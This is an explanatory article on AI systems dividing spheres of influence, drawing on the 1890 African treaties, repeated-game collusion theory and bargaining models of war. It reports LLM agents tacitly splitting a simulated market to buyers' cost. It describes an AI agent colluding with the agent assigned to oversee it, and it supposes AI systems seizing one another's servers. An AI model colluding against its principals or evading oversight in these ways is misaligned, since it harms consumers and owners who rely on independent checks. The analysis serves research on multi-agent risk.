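# Agreements between AI systems to divide spheres of influence and not interfere with one another

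## What it means for AI systems to divide spheres of influence

Two or more AI systems divide spheres of influence when each acts freely in its own domain and stays out of the others'. A domain can be a market, a codebase, part of a country's infrastructure or, in writing about far more capable systems, a region of space. The systems may agree to this openly, or they may stay out of each other's domains without any of them proposing it.

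*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) describes a small case in which two AI agents ran rival firms in a simulated market. Each firm could make two products, one for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the product that was cheaper to make was different for each firm. Both were LLM agents, programs that use a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to choose actions, in this case how many units of each product to make in the next round. The agents could not send each other messages, and their instructions did not mention sharing the market. In a run that the paper presents as representative, each agent nevertheless gave up the product that its rival could make for less, and neither went back.

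Whether that amounts to an agreement, and whether anyone should object to it, depends on distinctions that diplomats and economists drew long before AI systems existed.

### The diplomatic meaning

The *Anglo-German Treaty*, signed in Berlin on 1 July 1890 and reprinted in German History in Documents and Images, set out where Britain and Germany could each expand in Africa. Much of the text describes boundaries, which run up rivers, round the northern slope of Kilimanjaro and across Lake Victoria along the first degree of south latitude. In the operative part, Article VII, each power promises not to interfere in the other's sphere by acquiring territory, concluding treaties, taking on protectorates or sovereign rights, or hindering the other's expansion there. In the *Anglo Portuguese Treaty London 1890*, Britain and Portugal similarly promised not to make treaties, accept protectorates or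 perform acts of sovereignty in each other's spheres, but only for as long as the agreement ran.

A sphere of influence gives a power weaker rights than ownership. Germany obtained a promise only from Britain, and powers that had not signed the treaty were not bound by it. The people living within the agreed boundaries had no say either. The Sultan of Zanzibar was not a party to the treaty, but in Article XI Britain promised to use its full influence to get him to cede the island of Mafia and a stretch of the mainland to Germany in return for compensation.

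The definition carries over fairly easily to AI systems. Acquiring means taking over customers, files, accounts or servers in the other system's domain. Treating means making side deals with whoever operates there, for instance by recruiting software agents that work for the other system. Obstructing means blocking the other system's growth or undoing its work. In a non-interference agreement, stated or unstated, each party does none of these things in the others' domains. The border between domains can be a river, a product line or a folder in a shared codebase.

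The men who signed in Berlin acted on behalf of governments. An AI agent also acts for somebody, its principal, but it can settle into one half of a market without the principal approving the arrangement or even noticing it.

### Why staying out needs an explanation

Lin and colleagues set the price of each product at $100 minus half the total number of units the two firms brought to market. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it can produce more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round.

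If each firm stays out of the other's market, it does best by selling 60 units of its cheap product. The price rises to $70, and each firm earns $1,800. Both firms gain from dividing the markets, but the division is not a Nash equilibrium in a single round. A firm that cared only about that round would also sell 20 units of its costlier product in the rival's market at $60 each, earning an extra $200.

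Firms usually meet again, and the standard model of this is a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice each round and can react to what happened before. A firm that enters a rival's market today may face that rival in its own market tomorrow. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. At 0.9, $100 in the next round is worth $90 now. At 0, future payoffs count for nothing, so the $200 decides the choice. Nobody has a good estimate of this number for LLM agents. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent's effective patience may depend on its prompt and reward structure as well as on the underlying model.

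Enforcement is a response that makes a breach unprofitable, and the prospect of a weaker response does not restrain a party. The textbook example is the trigger strategy, in which a party stays out until the other party enters, then returns to ordinary competition permanently. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) takes two requirements from the theory. The response must be triggered by departures from a prescribed path of play and make them unprofitable. Carrying it out must also be in the punisher's own interest once a departure occurs, since otherwise the threat is not credible.

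Neither requirement involves intent, so one can ask whether a program enforces a boundary without first deciding whether it means to. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, count a response as enforcement whatever rule produces it, even a rule that only copies the rival's last price.

### Deal, understanding or mere separation

Three quite different things can lie behind two systems that keep out of each other's way.

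The parties may have an explicit deal, in which one proposes a boundary and the other accepts it. The 1890 treaty was such a deal, and two coding agents make one when they agree in messages which folders each will edit.

Two AI systems may have a tacit understanding without exchanging any proposal or acceptance. Each stays out of the other's sphere because it expects the other to stay out in return, or to retaliate if provoked. They reach this understanding through tacit coordination, in which agents settle on matching behaviour without sending such messages.

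The parties may also end up in separate spheres without regard to each other. For example, a firm may drop a product because it loses money on it, and would have dropped it no matter who else was selling it.

The last two can look identical from outside. In the simulated market, a firm that had withdrawn could have earned $200 by returning, so its costs alone do not explain why it stayed away. A cost of $70 instead of $50 would have explained it completely, because a lone seller charges $70, which would have left an entrant no margin. In both cases, the market ends with one seller per product. Lin and colleagues interpret the agents' failure to return as a sign that they implicitly understood that returning would bring retaliation. That may be right, but an agent that had never worked out that it could earn the $200 would also have stayed away.

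Programs that learn by trial and error can reach the same result in a less obvious way. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes "spontaneous coupling", in which programs that are slow to learn the value of competing overestimate the value of colluding, and keep colluding without any threat to enforce it. The paper is about collusion in general, but two learners could plausibly each undervalue the other's territory because they rarely try it.

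The difference affects how long a separation will last. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) examines programs that keep prices high despite having no memory of past play, which economists call spurious collusion. This collusion proved very sensitive to whether the programs update their prices at the same moment, so it is unlikely in many real settings. Programs that could see and react to the rival's current price were much better at keeping prices high.

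AI agents also make it harder to tell a deal from an understanding. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that such agents may communicate in forms so unlike human ones that an observer may not recognise their messages. They add that two systems can act in step because of a common cause, without communicating at all. Lin and colleagues always paired a model with a copy of itself. Two copies that face mirror-image costs may well reason their way to mirror-image choices, and it is not clear whether to call that an understanding between two parties or a single model's habit appearing in both copies.

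### Price collusion, division and cooperative AI

Collusion is cooperation among parties who ought to compete or act independently, at the expense of someone outside the arrangement. Its best-known form is the price cartel, in which firms fix a common price. In market division, which US regulators also treat as illegal, firms instead split products, customers or regions among themselves. The field of cooperative AI studies how AI systems can reach outcomes that benefit all the parties affected.

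| | Where the parties meet | What counts as a breach | Who gains | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price collusion | In the same market, at a high price | Undercutting | The sellers | Buyers |
| Division of spheres | Nowhere, so long as it holds | Entering the other's domain | The parties to the division | Buyers, and anyone else who relied on the parties to compete or to check each other |
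| Cooperative AI research | Wherever joint gains are possible | Breaking a commitment that serves everyone | Everyone affected, if it succeeds | People outside the cooperating group, if it goes wrong |

Parties that divide a market need to settle only on a boundary, and each can then set its own price without consulting anyone, whereas a price cartel has to settle on a new price whenever costs change. Prices still rise under a division, as they did from $63 to $70 in the worked example.

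Dividing a market is harder to distinguish from cooperative AI than the table suggests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes the field as research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Taken literally, this includes helping two firms split a market, since together they earn about $711 a round more than they would by competing. Whether the split improves joint welfare depends on whose welfare is counted. The paper separates an individual perspective, which pursues one agent's goals, from a planner's perspective, which considers the welfare of a whole population, and only the planner's perspective includes the buyers. By the same arithmetic, consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by about $889 a round across the two products. The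 buyers lose more than the firms gain, even though every unit now comes from the cheaper producer. This fits the definition in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), where collusion means that agents keep their payoffs above the Nash level while a third party's welfare falls below it. Tran and Yu would also require enforcement before calling it collusion.

Dafoe and colleagues discuss exclusion and collusion first among the things that could go wrong with the field. They still hypothesize that large and broadly distributed gains in cooperative skill tend to do good overall. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, and that the harm to people left out is a second-order effect that will often be smaller. Much of that argument depends on the gains being broadly distributed, so it gives little reason to expect good from two systems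 that divide a domain between themselves, which are a very small cooperating group. Dafoe and colleagues also observe that once a third player joins a purely rivalrous game, some pair will typically have an opportunity to cooperate, if only against the third.

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. In one experiment, they trained one GPT-3.5 model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without that training failed in 2 of 40. Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome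 in which one party could have done better without making the others worse off, which includes overfishing a shared lake as well as war. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people don't want them to.

In this scheme, non-interference can either prevent a failure or be one. Suppose two agents share a server and each keeps out of the other's files. If they work for one owner on one task, they have avoided miscoordination. If they work for two owners who both want the machine's capacity, they have avoided a conflict, which should please both owners. But if the owner put the second agent there to check the first one's files, the same restraint is collusion, and it harms the owner, who is outside the arrangement. Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for making AI safe depend on AI systems not cooperating, including proposals in which some systems oversee others.

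Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that agents that learn to defer to a group become more willing to collude on a large scale, while agents that learn to compete may turn to conflict and exploitation. He wants agents that can coordinate without secretly colluding and avoid turf wars without being easy to exploit, but he thinks researchers are far from knowing how to balance those aims.

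For any pair of AI systems that might keep apart, there are therefore two questions. The first is whether they can arrive at a division when nobody assigns one and each has to guess which line the other has in mind. The second is whether anything keeps them to that division afterwards. The firm that sells 20 units in its rival's market might meet a response that costs it more than the $200 it made. If it meets no response, the boundary has lasted only because neither firm had tried to cross it.

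## Repeated-game theory: when staying out of a rival's territory pays

In the market that Lin and colleagues set up, a firm gains $200 by selling in its rival's market for one round. Whether that gain is worth taking depends on how the rival responds and how heavily the firm weighs later rounds. The comparison needs three payoffs. Let C be what a party earns in a round when both keep to the division, D what it earns in a round when it breaches and the other has not yet reacted, and N what it earns in a round of open competition, the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The interesting case is when D is larger than C and C is larger than N.

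Suppose both parties use the trigger strategy, staying out until somebody enters and competing openly for ever after. With a discount factor of δ, a party that keeps to the division earns C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A party that breaches earns D once and N in every later round, or D + δN/(1 − δ) in all. Keeping to the division pays at least as well if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ)

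and, after multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging, if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The numerator, D − C, is the immediate gain from breaching. The denominator is that gain plus C − N, the amount the breacher loses in each later round. A smaller gain or a larger later loss lowers the threshold. If every party meets the condition, the division is self-enforcing and needs no court or contract. The threat of open competition is credible because each firm would already be doing the best it can against the other, so neither would gain by ending the punishment alone. But two firms that could talk might agree to end it together, and if they expected to, the threat would be weaker than the formula implies.

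### A worked example

In that market, each product sells for 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the two firms' combined output. Each product costs one firm $40 a unit and the other $50.

The division earns each firm $1,800 a round, so C is 1,800. A firm that breaches enters a market where its rival already sells 60 units. If it adds q units there, the price is 70 − q/2 and its profit on them is (70 − q/2 − 50)q, which peaks at $200 when q = 20. Adding this to the $1,800 makes D 2,000. N is about 1,444, made up of about $1,089 from the product a firm produces cheaply and $356 from the other. The threshold is 200/556, or 0.36.

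At a discount factor of 0.5, keeping to the division is worth $3,600 over all rounds, and breaching it is worth about $3,444. At 0.3, breaching is worth more, about $2,619 compared with $2,571.

If both firms can make either product for $50 a unit, each firm sells 50 units at $75 under a division and earns $1,250. An entrant can also sell 25 units in its rival's market at $62.50, which raises its total to $1,562.50. Open competition leaves each firm with about $1,111. The threshold rises to 0.69. The entrant no longer has a cost disadvantage in its rival's market, so its gain from entering rises from $200 to $312.50. The division also no longer assigns each product to the firm that makes it more cheaply, so losing the division costs each firm only $139 a round instead of $356.

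The two equal firms can also collude by staying in both markets and each selling 25 units of each product, which keeps both prices at $75 and again earns each firm $1,250. A firm that cheats does best by selling 37.5 units of each, which earns it $1,406.25. The threshold discount factor is therefore about 0.53. At a discount factor of 0.6, these firms could share both markets at the monopoly price but could not divide them, because a firm that already has half a market gains less by expanding than an outsider gains by entering.

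When the firms' costs differ, the ranking reverses and division becomes the easier arrangement to sustain. If the firms split each market evenly at $70, each would make half its units at the higher cost. Each would earn $1,500, or $1,625 in a round when it cheated, and the threshold would be 0.69, compared with 0.36 for division. Division is easiest to sustain between parties with different strengths, but it is not always the easiest form of collusion. Two AI systems that specialise in different work resemble the firms with unequal costs, while two copies of one general system with the same tools and access resemble the firms with equal costs.

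### What contact in several markets adds

Each firm in the example stays out of its rival's market to protect its profits in its own. It earns nothing in the rival's market under the division and would earn $356 a round there in open competition, so that market alone gives it no reason to stay out. A division between two parties therefore needs at least two domains, and a threat that entering one will bring retaliation in the other.

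Economists suspected early on that such threats soften competition. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2011) quotes Corwin Edwards, who wrote in 1955 that a large enterprise that attacks another in one place gains little compared with what it may lose if the other retaliates in many places. He concluded that large firms have an incentive "to live and let live". When rivals meet in several markets, economists call it multimarket contact.

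In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) worked out when Edwards's idea holds for firms that collude over prices in markets they share. If the firms are identical and so are the markets, sharing more markets doesn't make collusion easier to sustain. A firm that expects punishment in every market has no reason to cheat in only one. With ten identical markets, the gain from cheating and the later loss are both ten times as large, so the ten cancels out of (D − C)/(D − N).

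When markets differ, firms may have more deterrence than they need in one and can use the surplus to support collusion in another. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives a numerical example. Two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper seller takes every customer, so collusion in a single market requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.5. In a second market the discount factor per round is δ², as it would be if the firms met there only every other round, so collusion there requires δ² to be at least 0.5, or δ at least 0.707. If the firms treat cheating in either market as cheating in both, they need only δ + δ² to be at least 1, which holds from δ = 0.618. At δ = 0.65, the first market's surplus of 0.15 more than covers the second's shortfall of about 0.08.

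Differences between firms can also help them collude. Some of Bernheim and Whinston's examples are close to a division of spheres, because each firm has an advantage in one market, perhaps due to the expense of shipping to the other, and the colluding firms do best if each stays out of the market where it is weak. *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition* (Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga, 2021) calls the property that matters "symmetric positioning", meaning that one firm finds it easier to resist cheating in one market and its rival finds it easier in the other. The paper studied the two leading Israeli sellers of packaged hummus and instant coffee, and estimated that contact across the two products could raise prices only slightly, partly because the firms were not symmetrically positioned. Most earlier empirical work, including studies of airlines,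 had found that multi-market contact does raise prices.

The result for identical markets also depends on firms valuing every dollar equally. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* considers firms that value an extra dollar less the more they already have, because of taxes, managers' incentives or imperfect financial markets. For these firms, winning two markets is worth less than twice as much as winning one, and losing two hurts more than twice as much as losing one. Multimarket contact always helps such firms collude, and may let them collude in every market even when they could not collude in any one market alone.

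### Collusion by avoiding entry

Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, added a step to Bernheim and Whinston's model. In each round, firms first decide which markets to be in, then set prices or quantities after seeing each other's decisions. A firm can surprise its rivals by deciding to enter a market, but they adjust before it sells anything there.

In this model, a division can hold at some discount factor below 1 if each party earns more as the only seller in its own markets than it would from open competition in all the divided markets. The party with the smallest share is the most tempted to enter the others' markets, so an even split is the most stable. In shared markets, however, differences between the markets help sustain collusion.

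Entry costs make the division more stable, because an entrant has to pay them before it gains anything. In the unequal-cost example, where the entrant catches its rival unprepared, a one-time entry cost of $100 would lower the threshold from 0.36 to 0.22.

Advance sight of an entrant has an effect that depends on how firms compete. If they set prices and their products are close substitutes, an incumbent that sees an entrant coming cuts its price, and the entrant earns almost nothing. If they set quantities, the incumbent makes room. With unequal costs it reduces its output from 60 units to about 47, and the entrant earns $356 in the invaded market instead of $200. Visible entry then makes the division harder to sustain:

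| Lowest discount factor that sustains the arrangement | Quantities, costs of $40 and $50 | Quantities, all costs $50 | Prices, all costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division, entry takes the rival by surprise | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Division, rival sees entry and adjusts | 0.50 | 0.80 | about 0 |
| Even split of both markets at the monopoly price | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Byford and Gans's general rule is that avoiding entry is more stable than sharing markets whenever a firm would gain less by entering a rival's market than by cheating in shared markets. This condition holds under fierce price competition, but not when identical firms compete on quantity and face a straight-line demand curve.

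As the threshold approaches zero, collusion becomes hard to distinguish from mere separation. If an entrant would earn nothing even in its first round, the firms would stay apart without any threat. Byford and Gans rule out this extreme by assuming that entry always brings some profit.

### Why entry is easier to detect than a small price cut

A party can punish cheating only if it notices it, and cheating is hard to notice in a shared market because the cheat is only selling slightly more of what it already sells there. If one of the equal-cost firms sells 30 units instead of 25, the price drops from $75 to $72.50, but a month of weak demand could cause the same drop. The economist George Stigler raised this objection to simple theories of cartels. As Clarke (1983) summarises it, what looks like cheating may be an outlying observation.

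An entrant may also start small, but it adds a second seller to a market that should have only one. Byford and Gans list what a firm may need before selling in a new place: premises, local staff, licences and marketing. Incumbents can watch most of this happen. In an Australian case they recount, the publisher Rural Press received copies of pages from a neighbouring newspaper that carried advertising from Mannum, a town Rural Press regarded as its own. It drafted a letter warning that it might expand into the neighbour's area. The neighbour left Mannum, and the courts fined both companies for an anti-competitive agreement.

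Before turning to harder cases, Green and Porter (1984) also argued in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* that poaching in a geographically divided market "would be quickly and surely detected". It would invite retaliation, so nobody would poach, and an observer would see only monopolists keeping to their own territories.

Software can enter a market faster. In Lin and colleagues' simulation, an agent enters by choosing a quantity above zero. Its rival can easily see the entry in the round's results but cannot see it in advance, so the table's first row applies. An agent that first had to obtain access rights or open an account would be more like Byford and Gans's entrant.

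### What makes a division break down

The formula directly describes failure through impatience, which depends on how quickly the other side responds as well as on how much a party values the future. A round lasts as long as a breach goes unanswered. If a firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, its discount factor is 0.99 when the rival takes a month to respond, 0.9 when it takes a year, and 0.35 when it takes ten years. The last figure is just too low to sustain even the unequal-cost division. Programs that can react within minutes therefore need very little patience in the ordinary sense, as long as they give some weight to later rounds.

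A known last round makes the agreement even harder to sustain. Neither party can be punished for what it does in the last round, so both enter the other's territory. Both can foresee this in the round before, when staying out no longer gains them anything, so they enter then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. It holds whenever the one-round game has a single Nash equilibrium, as the example does. Lin and colleagues ran their market for 50 rounds without telling the agents how many there would be, to avoid this problem.

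An uncertain end is much less harmful, because the chance of another round multiplies the discount factor. A firm that valued later profits as highly as present ones would keep to the unequal-cost division as long as another round was at least 36% likely. Lin and colleagues also point out that people in experiments sometimes keep cooperating when they know which round is last, and that language models may show similar biases. The backward reasoning assumes perfectly rational players, so it may not describe an LLM agent.

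When firms have only noisy information about each other's behavior, the punishments that deter cheating also reduce their profits. In Green and Porter's model, firms share a market and see its price, but not one another's output. They restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, then compete openly for a fixed number of rounds before restricting it again. Weak demand can also push the price below the trigger, so price wars break out even though nobody has cheated. The firms know that nobody has, because cheating is unprofitable in equilibrium, but they start the price war anyway because cheating would become profitable if low prices went unpunished. This scheme is much more complicated than a rule of staying out of each other's markets. Green and Porter thought firms could in principle arrive at it tacitly, but found it more natural to assume an explicit agreement because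 the firms have so much to coordinate.

Linking markets can spread a breakdown in collusion from one market to another. Thomas imagines two markets, each with a one-in-four chance of a bad signal. If firms treat the markets separately, collusion survives in both with probability 9/16, in one with probability 6/16 and in neither with probability 1/16. If a bad signal in either market ends collusion in both, collusion still survives in both with probability 9/16, but it collapses in both with probability 7/16.

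A division enforced by watching for visible entry avoids most false alarms, but a party can still enter by mistake. Byford and Gans consider a manager who doesn't know about the arrangement and expands into a rival's market. Under the trigger strategy, one such mistake ends the division for good. Punishing entry with a single round of open competition sacrifices less profit, but it also deters less. With unequal costs and surprise entry, it would raise the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the division from 0.36 to 0.56. With equal costs, one round is never enough, since the entrant gains $312.50 and loses only $139. At a discount factor of 0.9, the punishment would have to last three rounds. Byford and Gans show that parties with several markets each can do better by responding in proportion, entering for one round the same share of the offender's markets as it entered of theirs.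 This costs less when the entry was a mistake, and it deters deliberate entry at least as well as entering all the offender's markets for one round.

More parties usually make collusion harder. When firms share a market and compete on price, the threshold is 1/2 for two firms, 2/3 for three and 9/10 for ten, because each added firm shrinks a member's share of the collusive profit, while a firm that cheats still takes the whole market. In the equal-cost example with visible entry and one market per firm, the threshold for a division falls from 0.80 with two firms to 0.78 with three, because three-way competition is a harsher punishment, then rises to 0.86 with ten. Byford and Gans's conclusion that the threshold for a division rises with every added member is therefore not quite right for this example.

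*Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) studied European merger cases and found that the European Commission also saw tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to markets with two roughly equal firms. This finding shows where a regulator expects collusion, which may not be where it occurs. It is consistent with the example, in which the two firms are equally strong overall but in different products.

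A newcomer has no territory to lose by entering, so its C is zero and no discount factor will keep it out if it can make money inside. The division makes entry more likely to be profitable. A firm with a cost of $65 a unit would lose money at the open-competition price of about $63, but could profit at $70. The incumbents can offer the newcomer a territory, fight it, or tolerate it, and each option reduces what the division is worth to them. European courts recognise this difficulty. The conditions they set out in 2002 for tacit coordination, reviewed in *Package deal* by the economics consultancy Oxera, include "external stability" alongside transparency and deterrence.

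A division that was stable when the parties made it can fail if one territory grows in value. Suppose one of the two markets in the unequal-cost example gains customers, so that it takes more units at every price. If it grows by half, the firm that has to stay out needs a discount factor of 0.63 instead of 0.36 to keep to the agreement. If it doubles, that firm would earn $1,800 a round from open competition in both markets, the same as under the division, so no amount of patience would keep it out. With equal costs, growth of a quarter is enough to make the division fail in this way.

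Byford and Gans suggest that parties can leave a very large market open to everyone and divide only the small ones. Makers of beer and soft drinks, for instance, compete hard in supermarkets but sign exclusive deals with individual restaurants and stadiums. Competition in the main market therefore doesn't prove that firms are competing in the smaller ones.

A temporary jump in value is less dangerous than a permanent one, but it still raises the threshold. If the rival's market were five times its usual size for a single round, the temptation in the unequal-cost example would be $1,000 and the later losses would not change, so the threshold in that round would be 0.74. *Multimarket Contact under Demand Fluctuations* (Sekiguchi, 2015) studies such swings for firms that share markets and compete on price. If a market is three times as profitable in good rounds as in equally likely bad ones,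 full collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.6 instead of 0.5. Between those two values, adding markets almost always brings the firms closer to full collusion, because good rounds in some markets coincide with bad rounds in others.

### Many equilibria

Meeting the threshold makes a division possible but does not guarantee it. By the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs the game allows, provided each gets more than the others could force on it. Endless open competition is also an equilibrium at every discount factor, because a firm that expects its rival to be in both markets does best to be in both itself. Eizenberg and colleagues note that, for their own estimates, satisfying the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a particular outcome.

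In the unequal-cost example, the firms have a reason to prefer one boundary. If each firm took the product it makes at the higher cost, it would earn $1,250 a round, less than the $1,444 it earns under open competition, so the threat of returning to open competition would not deter either firm from entering the other's market. With equal costs, the two possible divisions have the same payoffs and the same threshold of 0.69, and firms that guess differently end up in the same market. Experiments are needed to show how parties pick one boundary without talking.

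Byford and Gans leave the question of how firms come to divide a market to later research, but they suggest one way it could happen. Two retail chains start in different parts of a country and expand until they are about to overlap. They may compete in a few border towns, see how much it costs them, and expand no further. Neither chain needs to propose a boundary, because each already holds the region where it started.

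## Bargaining theory: why a division can fail although fighting costs both sides

A retail chain that expands into a rival's region may take some customers, but the rival survives and can retaliate in the chain's own region. The repeated-game argument depends on the threat of retaliation, which would not deter a chain that could disable its rival first. States can conquer each other, and an AI system might lock another out of its accounts, delete its files or take over its servers. When parties can seize what the others hold as well as compete, a division holds only if each expects to do better by keeping to it than by fighting for more.

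Fighting costs both sides, so there should be a division that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) used a bargaining model to ask why states still fail to find one, and several writers on AI have since used the same kind of model.

### Divisions that beat fighting

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Together they expect only 80, because the fight uses up 20. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both as fighting. If p is A's chance of winning, and a and b are the costs to A and B as shares of the prize, the range for A's share runs from p − a to p + b.

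Unequal strength moves this range without closing it. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, A would get between 70 and 90, and B would still do better with its small share than by fighting. So one side's greater strength, or the absence of anyone to stop it from attacking, is not enough to explain a fight. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why parties fail to reach a deal inside the range: private information that they have reason to misrepresent, and promises that they cannot bind themselves to keep. He considers a third reason, a prize that nobody can split, logically possible but less persuasive.

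### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B believes A's chance is 0.5. A therefore expects 70 from a fight and won't accept less. B expects 40, so it will give A at most 60. No split satisfies both, whatever A's true chance of winning is.

Fearon considers this only half an explanation. Each side should realise that the other may know something it does not, and by comparing their evidence honestly they would find a deal that both prefer to fighting. A full explanation also has to include what stops them from doing so.

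One obstacle is that each side gains from bluffing. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning is 0.6, but A does not know whether a fight would cost B 10 or 30, and thinks 30 twice as likely. A makes a single demand, which B can accept or answer by fighting. If A demands 70, B accepts in either case. If A demands 90, B accepts when its cost is 30 and fights when its cost is 10, so A expects about 77. A therefore demands 90 and runs a one-in-three risk of a fight, even though the two sides agree about their relative strength. If B announced that its cost was 10, A would learn nothing, because a B with a cost of 30 would announce the same thing in order to be left with 30 instead of 10. To be believed, B has to do something that a B with a cost of 30 would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops, and that can make a fight more likely.

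Some information also loses its military value once the other side knows it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. According to Fearon, Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. It could not persuade the Russians just by telling them how good its forces were, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

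*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to conflict between people and AI systems. It argues that information failures are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and AIs and humans analyse information differently. Two AI systems might analyse information the same way, but they would still have to measure each other's capabilities.

Two AI systems might disagree even after seeing the same evidence. Fearon assumes that fully rational parties with identical information reach identical estimates. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that this requires them to start from compatible prior beliefs. An AI system's prior beliefs could depend on the random numbers used to start its training, or on which opponents it happened to train against. One system might then make a serious threat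 that the other takes for a bluff.

### When one side is growing stronger

A party has a commitment problem when it cannot bind itself to keep a promise that it will later gain by breaking. This can cause a fight even if neither side has private information.

Suppose a prize is worth 100 in each of five rounds, and a single fight, which costs each side 10, settles who gets it in all remaining rounds. A's chance of winning is 0.6 in round one and 0.9 afterwards. If B fights at once, it expects 0.4 × 500 − 10 = 190. If B waits, it can get at most the whole 100 in round one. A then expects 0.9 × 400 − 10 = 350 from fighting for the remaining 400, so it will not leave B more than 50. B therefore gets at most 150 from peace, less than the 190 it expects from fighting at once. In Fearon's version, the growing side makes every demand, so B would get only the 30 it could expect from fighting in round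 two, for a total of at most 130.

A would also rather avoid the early fight, since it expects only 290 from it. If A gave B 40 in every round, A would get 300 and B 200, and both would be better off than if they fought. But B cannot rely on a promise to do this, because keeping it would give A only 240 over the last four rounds, and by then A could demand 370 and B would give in. B fights because of the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it neither suspects A of hostility nor expects an attack.

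A high discount factor can make a division fail here, although it helps to sustain one in a repeated market. If the rounds never end and the discount factor is 0.5, the rounds are worth 200 in total. B then expects 70 from a fight, which is less than A could concede in the first round alone. At a discount factor of 0.9, the rounds are worth 1,000, and B expects 390 from fighting now but, in Fearon's version, at most 181 from waiting.

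A can sometimes solve the problem by limiting its own growth. In the five-round example, if A let its chance of winning rise only to 0.75, peace could give B 190, as much as fighting would, and A would keep 310. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their incentive to attack before it grew stronger.

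*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* identifies power shifts as a source of commitment problems between AIs and people. Power shifts could plausibly cause the same problems between two AI systems. A developer can replace a model or connect it to more computing capacity much faster than a state can build an army, and the developers of rival systems are unlikely to make these upgrades at the same pace.

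The division itself can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns believed Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. Data centres are similar, because holding some makes it easier to take others. But Fearon says this causes war only if the smallest possible transfer produces a jump in one side's chances of winning. Parties that can trade in small pieces can preserve the balance of power at each step, and computing capacity comes in fairly small pieces.

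A commitment problem can arise even without growth if striking first brings an advantage. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated encounters do not help, because the one who gets shot cannot retaliate. In the example with a single prize, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A now needs at least 65 to hold back, but B will leave it at most 55, so no division is acceptable to both. With a smaller advantage, where the chances are 0.65 and 0.55, both would accept any division that gives A between 55 and 65. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages usually narrow this range, leaving less room for bluffs and errors, and seldom eliminate it. The size of the advantage between AI systems is hard to estimate, because it depends on whether one could disable the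 other before it reacted and on what backups the other had.

### A prize that nobody can split

If the prize can't be split, any peaceful settlement gives one party 100 and the other nothing. A expects 50 from a fight and B expects 30, so whichever gets nothing will fight.

Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this. A could take the prize and pay B between 30 and 50. The parties could also take turns, or hold a lottery that gives A a chance between 0.5 and 0.7 of winning the prize. He mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But a lottery still needs something to bind the loser. If B loses, it has nothing and fighting is again worth 30 to it, so the difficulty becomes another commitment problem.

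Software often makes sharing easier. Two programs can take turns on one processor many times a second, whereas the rival candidates whose claims to the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War could not take turns as king. Sole control over who may use a system is harder to share, because whoever holds it for one turn can refuse to give it up.

### Systems with different ideas of a fair division

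Even when both sides know which deals they would both accept, they still have to agree on one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, thinks that very capable AI systems could fail to do so, including systems that do exactly what their developers want.

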